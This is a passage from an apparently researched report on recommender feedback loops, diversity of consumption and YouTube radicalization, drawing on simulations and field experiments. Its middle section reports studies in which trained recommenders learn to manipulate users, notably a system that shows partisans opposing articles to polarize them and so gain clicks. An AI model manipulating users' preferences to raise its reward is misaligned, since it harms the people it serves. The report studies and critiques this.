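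score = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise.

Here s is the item's overall popularity, G is the user's own Gini coefficient, λ sets the size of a bonus for rare items, and c is her average number of interactions. Since c is the same for every item she considers, it doesn't affect her choice. The score includes nothing about her particular tastes, which affect her choice only through the candidates from her past. The rules also create a feedback loop of their own. As a user's consumption becomes more lopsided, G rises, she gives more weight to popularity, and popular items become even more popular.

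The measure itself may add to the trend. It is the average gap between the counts of any two items in a person's history, divided by twice the average count, and it does not account for how many items there are. Someone who only ever buys coffee scores 0, the most diverse score possible. Suppose a shopper buys coffee every month, along with one product she has never bought before. After six months she has bought coffee six times and six other products once each, and her score is 0.36. After 30 months it is 0.47, which counts as a loss of diversity even though her habits have not changed and she has now tried 30 other products. The simulation similarly adds 24 months of choices to six months of real data, so a rise of this kind could come partly from the histories getting longer.

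Comparing users with and without the recommender in the same month suggests that it causes little or none of the decline in individual users' variety. Averaged over the eight recommenders, the curves for the two groups start at different levels and then rise in much the same way, so only the gap between them reflects the recommender. That gap favours the recommender, since users who follow it have more even consumption. The end-of-run comparison that Barlacchi and colleagues call illusory is therefore the better guide to cause and effect, although it assumes that unaided users stick mostly to hits and old favourites. The recommender would look worse compared with real people who explored more on their own.

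For shoppers as a group, however, higher adoption on Amazon made purchases concentrate faster early on and increased the overlap between shoppers, so the recommenders caused some of both. The size of the effect depended heavily on the algorithm. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user already has, sent some purchases to niche items, while SpectralCF sent nearly all the growth to the most popular items.

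### Language models as recommenders and as users

A recommender built on a language model could reduce variety even before any retraining. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) replayed the viewing histories of 97 Americans and took the 30 videos that YouTube's sidebar offered at each point. They asked three language models to reorder the 30 to suit the viewer. When the instruction was only to personalize, the new order was more relevant but covered a narrower range of political views. This is evidence that a single reordering can narrow exposure, but the experiment has no feedback loop because the models did not learn from what anyone did next.

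In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated the retraining loop. They compared two conventional recommenders, which score each product separately, with two generative ones, which write out a product's code piece by piece, as YouTube's PLUM does. The data came from Amazon reviews of office products (4,905 users) and toys (19,412 users). A language model, Qwen3-8B, played every user. It received a profile written from a real customer's history, a record of its latest choices and a list of five products, and picked one. The recommender then retrained on the picks, and this cycle ran 15 times. The language model revised the profile every five cycles, so tastes were not entirely fixed.

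The table shows two of the measures. Overlap is the Jaccard index between two users' lists in the last cycle, averaged over pairs of users, and concentration is the Gini coefficient of how often each toy appeared in the lists.

| Recommender | Type | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Concentration, toys: first and last cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598, 0.907 |
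| Mamba4Rec | conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569, 0.760 |
| TIGER | generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933, 0.970 |
| OneRec | generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903, 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this. An overlap of 0.223 means that two lists of five share nearly two products, and 0.064 means they share a little over half a product. Individual lists also lost variety across product categories more slowly with the generative recommenders. The results for toys are less clear. OneRec ended with more overlap than either conventional recommender, and both generative systems were already so concentrated in the first cycle that they had little room to get worse, so their smaller change doesn't mean their recommendations were more varied.

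The product codes show where the generative systems' recommendations narrowed. The first part of a code picks out a broad region of the catalogue, and later parts pick out the product within it. On office products, the ten most common first parts accounted for 27 per cent of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 87 per cent in the last, while the final parts stayed fairly varied, so users still saw different products but from fewer regions. TIGER also lost more variety on office products when its codes were based on who bought what than when they were based on product descriptions. On the toys data, the largest version of OneRec kept about three times as many final parts in use as the smallest.

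A language model simulating a user can read a product description and give a reason for its choice, which a formula cannot. Researchers can also put several recommenders through the same cycles with the same starting users, which they could hardly do with real customers. This makes the method useful for finding out how a design fails under retraining, but it can't show how fast real people's feeds narrow. Yang and colleagues did not check the simulated choices against real behaviour, and they ran each configuration once. The simulated shoppers also have to choose one of the five products offered, and can't search for something else, get bored or leave, as real customers do when a list goes stale.

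The simulation also uses one model for every user. If Qwen3-8B is generally biased toward certain products, all 19,412 simulated toy buyers share that bias whatever their profiles contain, and a recommender retrained on their choices will learn it. Some of the growing overlap could then come from the model rather than from the retraining loop. Running the same agents with random lists, as Chaney and colleagues did with their formula-driven users, would help to separate the two effects, but the study has no such comparison.

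## Simulated users whose tastes change with what they are shown

Chaney and her colleagues gave their simulated users fixed tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, let tastes change. They modeled a user's interest in an item as a number that changes whenever the recommender shows her the item, and worked out when that number goes to an extreme. They call this reinforcement of interest an "echo chamber" and use "filter bubble" for a system that serves limited content. In this report's terms, the first is preference change and the second is exposure narrowing.

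### Interest that grows with clicks

In the simulated version of the model, a user's interest in an item, μ, can be any number. It is positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. If the recommender shows her the item, she clicks with probability

σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)),

which is 50 per cent at μ = 0, 88 per cent at μ = 2 and 12 per cent at μ = −2. A click raises her interest by a small amount δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. The average change per showing is therefore

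δσ(μ) − δ(1 − σ(μ)) = δ(2σ(μ) − 1).

If a simulated user's interest in an item is μ = 0.5 and each showing changes it by δ = 0.01, her interest rises to 0.51 if she clicks, with probability 0.62, and falls to 0.49 if she doesn't, an average rise of about 0.0024. At μ = 2 the average rise is 0.0076, because she clicks more often, and it approaches 0.01 as clicks become certain. Her interest takes about 300 showings to rise from 0.5 to 2. Below zero, she ignores the item more often than she clicks, and each time she ignores it her dislike deepens.

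Whether a user starts out liking or disliking an item nearly always determines which way that preference moves. With δ = 0.01, an item that starts at 0.5 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ending up disliked. The model therefore describes likes and dislikes becoming more extreme, and is of little use for studying how a feed might draw someone into a subject she disliked at first.

### Weak and strong degeneracy

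Jiang and colleagues define two ways in which interest can run away. Write μ₀ for the starting interest and μₜ for the interest after t showings. Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim sup |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞,

which means that it will at some time pass any limit, however far from the start, though it may come back afterwards. It is strongly degenerate if, with probability 1,

lim |μₜ − μ₀| = ∞,

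which means that it passes every limit and eventually stays beyond it. Nobody has infinite interest in anything, but the results carry over to a scale with two ends, where interest approaches an end instead.

Each definition comes with a theorem about an item that the recommender keeps showing for ever. The weak theorem needs a threshold, μ*. At or above the threshold there must always be some chance that the next showing raises interest, and at or below it some chance that the next showing lowers it:

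P(change ≤ 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ*, and P(change ≤ 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ*.

Weak degeneracy follows if a technical continuity condition also holds. The proof shows that, for any band of values from −B to B, interest has at least some fixed chance of leaving the band within a fixed number of showings. Since the showings never stop, interest eventually leaves the band.

The strong theorem adds two conditions. No single change may be larger than some constant, and the average change, written f(μ), must push outwards at both extremes by at least some ε > 0:

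f(μ) > ε when μ is high enough, and f(μ) < −ε when μ is low enough.

Then μₜ goes to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1. The simulated user meets these conditions when δ is positive, since her average change approaches δ as μₜ → +∞ and −δ as μₜ → −∞.

The paper applies the strong theorem to every item in its simulation, but it draws each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half of them are negative. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest and showing the item without a click raises it. With δ = −0.01, interest changes by an average of −0.0024 at μ = 0.5 and +0.0024 at μ = −0.5. Interest drifts towards zero from both sides, so the strong theorem doesn't apply to these items.

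The weak theorem still holds for these items, because a click and a non-click are both always possible. For δ = −0.01, interest stays within about 0.1 of zero roughly two thirds of the time. It will eventually reach 1, but this takes more than a billion billion showings on average. A user can therefore be "degenerate" in the weak sense even though their tastes never noticeably change in practice.

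### Five recommenders and one user

The simulation gave one user 100 items, with starting interests drawn at random between −1 and 1. At each of 5,000 steps a recommender showed her five items, and she could click on any number of them. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders and averaged the results over 30 runs:

- Random picks any five items.
- Oracle knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the five highest.
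- Optimal Oracle knows each item's δ and shows the five largest.
- UCB, a bandit algorithm, learns from clicks and adds a bonus for items that it has rarely shown.
- Thompson sampling, another bandit algorithm, draws a plausible click rate for each item from its record so far and shows the five highest draws.

The speed of change in a user's interests was the distance between their current and starting interests, divided by the number of steps. Optimal Oracle was by far the fastest, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. Under every recommender except Random, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five.

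Oracle pushes interest further than a bandit does because its predictions are perfect. It shows the user her current favourites, she clicks, her interest in them rises, and they remain her favourites. An item that stays in the top five for the whole run gets 5,000 showings, compared with about 250 per item under Random. A bandit uses some of its showings on items whose appeal is still uncertain, and these showings don't reinforce the favourites.

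Exploration can also speed the process up. Adding a little random noise to Oracle's estimates made interests move faster. Without noise, Oracle can settle on items that merely started high. Noise gives other items a chance, and some of those have a larger δ and soon overtake. More noise spread the showings more widely and slowed the process down again. Exploration is the usual way to correct a ranker that has settled on the wrong item, but here it helps the ranker find the item that raises the user's interest fastest.

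The measure of speed overstates the observable change in the user's behaviour. At μ = 5 she already clicks 99 per cent of the time. An item with δ = 0.01 that starts at μ = 0.5 reaches μ = 5 after about 640 showings, and any further drift adds to the measured distance while barely changing how often she clicks.

A growing stock of items helps because, in this model, interest in an item changes only when the recommender shows it. With a fixed stock, a recommender that shows five items at every step must show at least one item infinitely often. If the stock grows by five items a step, the recommender could in principle show each item only once. In runs of 10,000 steps, growing the stock from 100 to 600 items stopped the user's interests from running away under Random and, apart from a slight upward trend, under UCB. Under Thompson sampling, the stock had to grow to about 50,000. Under both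 oracles, interests ran away at every growth rate, since both keep returning to the same kind of item however many others are available.

How far this remedy carries over depends on what counts as an item, which for Jiang and colleagues can be a category as well as a single video or article. YouTube gets new videos all the time, but if a user is interested in chess in general and not just one chess video, each new chess video gives the system another chance to reinforce that interest.

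### What the model leaves out

The model has a single user whose interests change only in response to what the recommender shows her. It leaves out friends, other media and forgetting, so her interest in an item she doesn't see doesn't change. If her interest in everything also faded by 1 per cent per step, then at μ = 0.5 she would lose 0.005 per step, about twice the 0.0024 that an average showing adds. With δ at 0.01 or less, the fading would outweigh the gain at every other level of interest too, so her interest in an item would settle near zero even if the recommender showed it to her at every step.

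The simulated user also never tires of an item with a positive δ. Negative values are a crude way to represent boredom, because they also make her keener on things she ignores. The paper's appendix contains a simpler model that handles boredom better. In it, interest follows μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b, with k and b fixed for each item. If k is positive, interest almost always grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k whatever the recommender does. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.1, for example, it settles at 1. Whether real people are more like the first case or the second is an empirical question.

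Xu, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering*, object to the assumption that items are independent, because most recommenders rely on similarities between items. Their own model sorts items into groups and assumes that the recommender offers only items from groups in the user's recent history. If the user takes only what it offers, a group that drops out of her history can never return, and her consumption eventually narrows to one group without any change in her tastes. If she ignores the recommendations, even if only occasionally, and every group then has some chance of being her next choice, no group disappears for good.

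*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their existing tastes, and identifies conditions under which recommendations have no direct long-run effect on their opinions.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

Jiang's Oracle changes tastes as a side effect of showing people what they like. A stronger worry is that training could favour a system because it changes people. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximize clicks does best by making users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to satisfy. In the online forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) called this claim bold and surprising and asked what supported it.

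The claim depends on the period over which the system is trained to maximize clicks. Showing an article today that makes the user click more next week benefits a system rewarded for clicks over many days, but not a "myopic" system, which is rewarded only for the next click. YouTube's 2018 reinforcement-learning recommender, which had a horizon of a few hours, falls in between.

Rewarding a system only for immediate results may not be enough to keep it from changing users' tastes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. In the paper's small test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program rewarded only for the current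 round should defect, and with ordinary training it did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often learned to cooperate, even though each was still rewarded only for the current round. Selection favoured those that had cooperated earlier because they were in a better position when it took place. A platform that tries several ranking models for a month and keeps whichever gained the most engagement does something similar by hand.

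Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a type of article raised their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender's click predictions more accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of users faster. It had these larger effects on users only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60 per cent. Below that, it changed users less than ordinary training did. Rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the small test but did not work well in the news simulation.

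*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formalizes the worry as "user tampering". Tampering is "learnable" if a system can affect users' hidden interests and would earn more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.

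Their simulated system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Based on studies of polarization on social media, the researchers assumed that showing partisans the other side's articles makes them more likely to click on their own side's, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent. If each such article multiplies that chance by 1.1, showing the user seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones gets about 18 clicks on average, because the first seven raise her chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the maximum. Showing her 30 left-wing articles gets only 12. A myopic system, which maximizes only the chance of the next click, would never show her the right-wing articles.

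The strategy the trained system learned for left-wing users was roughly to spend the first quarter of the session testing their reactions, the second quarter mostly showing them right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of article. It also polarized partisans who were not in its training. It showed the centrist, whom its recommendations could not polarize, articles that matched her tastes.

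The researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulated users, so the result shows that a learning algorithm will find such an effect if it exists. It doesn't show whether the effect exists in real users. A crude rule that picked the first ten articles at random and then always recommended the best-performing source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this strengthens the concern about manipulation, because the algorithm kept settling on the manipulative strategy even though a less manipulative one earned nearly as much. The similar rewards also mean that a platform would have lost little by using the crude rule.

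### Penalizing induced changes

One response is to lower a system's score when it recommends something bad for the user. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) gives a reason this can fail. In its model, if tastes are fixed, the ranking that gets the most clicks also does the least harm, so a penalty changes nothing. The penalty matters only when the system's designers account for the effect of recommendations on tastes.

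Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating how a recommender would change users' tastes before a company deploys it. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network infers each person's changing tastes, and they then use it to simulate how those tastes would develop under a new recommender.

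To decide which changes are unwanted, they compared the user's tastes with those she started with and those she would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. They call the changes under the random recommender "natural" shifts. If the items she chooses would also have suited both of these other sets of tastes, the system has probably not changed her tastes much. They trained the penalized systems on an equally weighted sum of engagement as judged by her current tastes, her initial tastes, and her tastes under the random recommender.

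The researchers tested the idea on simulated users so they could check the estimates against the users' true tastes. The table shows total engagement per user, judged in the three ways. "Long-run" systems used reinforcement learning to maximize their total score over time.

| System in Carroll and colleagues | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
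| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement, but the items its users chose had about zero value when judged by their original tastes. It had shifted users toward tastes that made their choices less random and made them easier to satisfy. The myopic system shifted tastes in the same direction, but by less.

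The penalized long-run system scored best on both benchmarks, which is unsurprising, since it trained on them. However, its engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the level of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would matter to a company that sells advertising. The ranking of the long-run systems stayed the same when the researchers used the learned network instead of the true tastes, although the network overstated the unpenalized system's combined score, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33.

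The benchmarks also have problems. A random feed is a poor stand-in for life without a recommender, in which people search and ask their friends. If a system's suggestions led a listener to love jazz, that would count as too large a shift. The researchers accept that their method will flag some harmless changes, and they don't want systems to keep people's tastes fixed. They also say they chose a setting that gives a long-run system an incentive to manipulate users, and that real settings may not.

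### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these three studies shows a deployed recommender gaining by changing its users. Krueger and colleagues used a toy environment, Kasirzadeh and Evans call theirs highly abstracted, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". A study would have to show both that users' tastes changed and that the system's training rewarded the change. Experiments on X's feed can address whether users changed, by measuring their opinions, but not whether training rewarded it.

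The closest thing to an admission that recommenders change users' tastes is a remark by Minmin Chen, who led YouTube's 2018 reinforcement-learning paper. The New Statesman reported that she told a conference in 2019, "We can really lead the users towards a different state," and contrasted this with recommending familiar content. Her remark describes an aim, and the live tests in her paper did not measure users' tastes.

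A field experiment has since traced more of the feedback loop on a real platform. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video service's campaign to encourage sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the service boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest, but only for a randomly chosen group. That group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and its overall use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

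Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and so had rarely shown them any. After the campaign produced new data, the system updated and kept showing them more celebrity content. On this account, the users' tastes stayed the same and the system's estimate of them improved. The researchers support this explanation with changes in the mix of videos people saw and with differences between users who had previously seen many celebrity videos and those who had seen few.

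In Jiang's model, though, showing someone celebrity videos would itself make her like them more, and her clicks would then lead the system to show her more of them. The service's logs would look much the same in either case. With random assignment, researchers can tell that the campaign caused the extra viewing, but not which process was at work. Distinguishing the two would require a measure of taste that doesn't come from the feed, such as a survey of both groups before and after the campaign.

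## Films, podcasts and music: whether recommendations narrow what people consume

Researchers can check the simulations' predictions about variety against records of what people chose. Films, songs and podcasts are a useful test because the question is mostly how varied a person's choices are, rather than whether they are politically balanced. Researchers analysed users' ordinary choices of films on the website MovieLens and songs on Spotify, and Spotify ran a randomized experiment on podcasts.

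### Films on MovieLens

MovieLens, a film site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, recommends films by collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's ratings from those of people who have rated films similarly. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) asked whether the films recommended to each user, and the films each user rated, became more alike over time. They measured similarity with the tag genome, a dataset that describes a film's content using tags from users.

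In a blog post about the study, Nguyen (2014) explains that the team dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn the newcomer's tastes. They also dropped ratings from the next three months, partly because new users often rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks (the "Following Group") with users who had never taken any (the "Ignoring Group"), leaving out everyone in between.

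Nguyen found that a film-rating site's recommendations became slightly narrower over time. Users also rated a narrower range of films, but those who followed the recommendations narrowed less than those who ignored them, and gave films higher ratings. Nguyen concluded that some narrowing happens naturally as people develop preferences. The simulated shoppers in a study by Barlacchi and colleagues also narrowed whether or not they used a recommender, and those who used one ended up with more even consumption.

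Later accounts of the MovieLens result conflict. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that the followers were likely to watch a more diverse range of films. That is different from narrowing less, since a group can narrow less than another and still have the narrower range if it started with one. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites the study to support the claim that traditional algorithms tend to "pigeonhole" people into items like those they already enjoy, but omits the comparison that favoured the recommender.

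Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, simulated recommendations for users in the MovieLens data and found that long exposure substantially reduced variety. The recommender may not be responsible for all of such a decline, because Nguyen and colleagues found that real users who ignored its suggestions narrowed as well. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, built a simulation to explain this. Their simulated users choose increasingly similar items even without recommendations, which weaken that tendency but make users more like one another. The simulation was designed to reproduce the narrowing, so that result adds little independent support. Nguyen and colleagues measured variety within each user's ratings and did not test whether recommendations make users more alike.

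### Who takes the advice

Nobody assigned MovieLens users to follow or ignore recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose curious and settled viewers both start with a variety score of 100, and curious viewers fall to 95 and settled viewers to 80 whatever the site recommends. If 80% of followers but only 20% of ignorers are curious, the followers' average falls to 92 and the ignorers' to 83. The followers narrow less even though the recommender has no effect.

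Following the recommendations could even be doing harm. If it lowered each follower's score by a further 5 points, their average would be 87, which still looks better than 83. Comparing each group's first and last blocks removes constant differences, such as one group having broader tastes throughout, but not differences in how the two groups' tastes would have changed anyway. Random assignment would have removed those too.

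The records also leave out people who quit MovieLens before rating enough films to fill a block, including any who left because the recommendations bored them. MovieLens predicts how much a person will enjoy a film, so its effects may differ from those of a system that maximizes clicks or watch time.

### Songs that users pick and songs that Spotify picks

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of listening by the same people, using records of about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users over 28 days in July 2019. "Organic" listening came from users' searches, their own collections and playlists made by other users. "Programmed" listening came from personalized playlists, radio stations generated from a song, and playlists made by Spotify's editors, so it was not purely algorithmic.

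The team, most of whom worked at Spotify, placed every song in a 40-dimensional space by training a model on more than 850 million playlists. Songs that often appear on the same playlists sit close together. For each user they then computed a "generalist-specialist score":

GS = Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σ wⱼ.

Here sⱼ is the position of song j, wⱼ is the number of times the user played it, and μ is the average position of all her plays. The cosine is 1 when a song lies in the same direction as her average and falls as the two directions diverge. A listener who plays only near-identical songs scores close to 1, while one who splits her plays equally between two songs at right angles to each other scores 0.71. A lower score means more variety. Among heavy listeners, the scores centred on about 0.5.

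For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening. Anderson and colleagues compared each person's programmed listening with her own organic listening, so differences in how curious people are can't explain the gap. They raise two possible explanations, that the algorithms push people towards less varied music and that people use the two kinds of listening for different purposes. Someone might put on a running playlist for a run, for example, and search for songs when she wants something new.

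Even if the algorithms chose narrow sets, they could broaden a person's listening overall. Suppose a woman plays folk and jazz equally on her own and Spotify plays her only techno, with the three styles represented by vectors at right angles to each other. Her organic score is 0.71 and her programmed score is 1. If she hears the three styles equally often, her total listening is more varied than her organic listening alone, with a score of 0.58. To find out whether Spotify narrows her listening, researchers would need to know what she would have played without the programmed songs.

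Users' diversity scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019. Those whose listening became more varied over the year had mostly shifted away from programmed listening and towards their own playlists. This is consistent with programmed listening limiting variety, but also with people becoming keener on music, then exploring more and making more playlists.

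Varied listeners were also more likely to stay. Among the least active subscribers, the most specialized left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers, compared with 5 points above for generalists. Among the most active users of the free service, extreme generalists subscribed at a rate 38 points above average, and extreme specialists at 3 points above. If variety causes people to stay, a recommender that narrows listening could lose Spotify subscribers even while it increases plays. Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell whether it does, because engaged music lovers may both listen more widely and be more loyal.

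They also ran a one-week randomized test on 540,000 users of the free service who opened playlists of hits from particular decades. Ranking the songs by similarity to a user's past listening, rather than by popularity, produced 26 per cent more plays among specialists but only 10 per cent more among generalists. This suggests that a system trained on plays gains most from close personalization with listeners whose tastes are already narrow, though the test did not measure whether the ranking changed the variety of anyone's listening.

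### Podcasts chosen by listening history or by popularity

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that measured variety in podcast listening. It ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. All of them saw a row of ten suggestions, "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home page. In the treatment group, a neural network chose the ten from the user's music history and demographic information. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country.

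Personalization increased the number of people who played at least one podcast by 36 per cent and plays per user by 29 per cent. The whole gain came from people who would otherwise not have played any. Holtz and colleagues estimate that those who would have listened anyway played an average of 0.08 fewer podcasts.

To measure each user's variety, the researchers used Shannon entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories:

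H = −Σ s ln s,

where s is the share of the user's plays in a category. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, someone who divides her plays equally between two categories scores 0.69, and someone who divides them among four scores 1.39.

Across everyone in the experiment, personalization raised average entropy by 21 per cent. This intention-to-treat effect mostly reflects the extra listeners, since a person who plays no podcasts scores 0. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy was 11.5 per cent lower with personalization. The 36 per cent increase in listeners, combined with this lower entropy per listener, roughly accounts for the 21 per cent overall rise.

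Personalization changed who became a listener, so the comparison among listeners is not a clean experimental result. Assuming that personalization put nobody off, about 27 in every 100 listeners in the treatment group would not have played a podcast if they had been shown popular podcasts instead, and these people may have had different habits from the rest. Holtz and colleagues therefore used a statistical method to estimate the effect on people who would have listened in either case, and found that the diversity of their listening fell by 11.3 per cent. Researchers can't observe which listeners belong to this group, so the estimate depends on the method's assumptions, but it is the study's best evidence that personalization narrowed individual consumption.

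The fall in diversity may be weaker evidence of narrowing taste than it seems. The reported effects imply that people who would have listened anyway played only about 1.6 podcasts each during the fortnight. With so few plays, the category tags that podcasters attach to their shows strongly affect the diversity score. Holtz and colleagues divided each play equally among a show's tags, so someone who played only one show scored 1.39 if it had four tags and 0 if it had one. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall came from listeners with personalized recommendations choosing shows with fewer tags.

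The experiment also measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from her group's average. This distance was 6 per cent larger with personalization. Part of the increase arose because individual listening narrowed, and a person who concentrates on one category is usually further from the average than someone who samples several.

### Whether the change lasted

Personalization also affected listening that did not begin on the home page. Plays from search, users' libraries and other parts of the app rose by 10 per cent, and entropy was 3 per cent lower among people who listened through those routes. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have affected people's preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found shows on the home page and later returned to them through their libraries.

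In data up to mid-July, the effects on plays, the variety of each person's listening and the differences between listeners shrank quickly or disappeared once the experiment ended. This is evidence against a lasting change in preferences, but Spotify also changed how often podcasts appeared on the home page during those months, which makes the later figures harder to interpret.

The experiment could not show the effects of repeated retraining because it had no feedback loop. Spotify fixed each user's ten suggestions beforehand and removed the row as soon as the user played or followed any podcast, so the effect came from a single list. A system that kept learning from users' choices might narrow those choices further or, if it sometimes suggested unfamiliar podcasts, introduce users to new categories.

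### Why the simulations and experiments disagree

Chaney and her colleagues found that most recommenders made simulated users more alike, and that ranking by popularity had the strongest effect. The podcast result is consistent with this, because Spotify's control group got suggestions ranked by popularity, and replacing those with personalized suggestions should make listeners less alike. The Spotify experiment can't show whether personalized suggestions make listeners more or less alike than having no suggestions.

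The same problem complicates the comparison with Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), who simulated recommendations based on past consumption. Their recommender drew everyone towards blockbusters and reduced the differences between users, with little effect on the variety of each user's choices. Spotify's personalized list increased the differences between users and reduced the variety of each user's choices, but Spotify compared it with a list made up entirely of blockbusters.

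Two earlier field experiments also produced different results. Lee and Hosanagar's test at an online retailer is the main experimental support for the diversity paradox. According to Holtz and colleagues, adding a recommender there kept individual variety the same or slightly increased it, but reduced variety across the whole group. A 2019 experiment by Claussen and colleagues on another website found that personalization reduced individual variety, including in sections that were not personalized.

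Holtz and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the different algorithms and settings, and partly to what the researchers counted. Lee and Hosanagar looked at how sales were spread across products, whereas the Spotify team looked at categories. A reader who buys four detective novels instead of one has bought a more varied set of products, but all from one category. The retailer's experiment also compared a recommender with no recommender, while Spotify compared two recommenders, so both results could hold on the same platform.

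## YouTube and radicalization: what audits and viewing records found

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known case against YouTube's recommender in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), a New York Times essay in which she wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article, YouTube began to play her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened a second account and watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended left-wing conspiracy videos. Even jogging videos led to videos about ultramarathons. She argued that Google earns more the longer people watch, and that its algorithm seemed to have learned that people stay for material more extreme than what they started with.

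Some of Tufekci's evidence came from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer. The Wall Street Journal, working with him, had found that YouTube often recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news. Morris (2018), in Fortune's *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called Tufekci's own exercise unscientific but noted that the Journal had reached similar conclusions. In 2019 the New York Times told the story of Caleb Cain, who said he had been radicalized through YouTube.

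If these accounts are right, recommendations should become more extreme the further a viewer follows them, they should lead viewers of mainstream videos to extreme channels, and the videos should change what those viewers believe. Researchers can test the first two predictions by recording what YouTube recommends. To test the third, they need to ask the same people for their opinions more than once, which few have done.

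### Recommendations for a viewer with no history

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, sorted 281 channels into three communities and added 68 mainstream media channels for comparison. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose group of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views. The "alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but disowns them, and the "alt-right" supports ideas such as a white ethnostate.

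For "Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube", researchers collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 without logging in to an account. They then simulated a viewer who starts at one channel and follows five recommendations at random. At the time, YouTube recommended related channels as well as videos. A viewer who started in the alt-lite reached an alt-right channel about one time in 25 through channel recommendations and about one time in 2,000 through video recommendations. The video figure is probably too high, because the simulated viewer could not leave the sample, and more than three quarters of the video recommendations pointed outside it.

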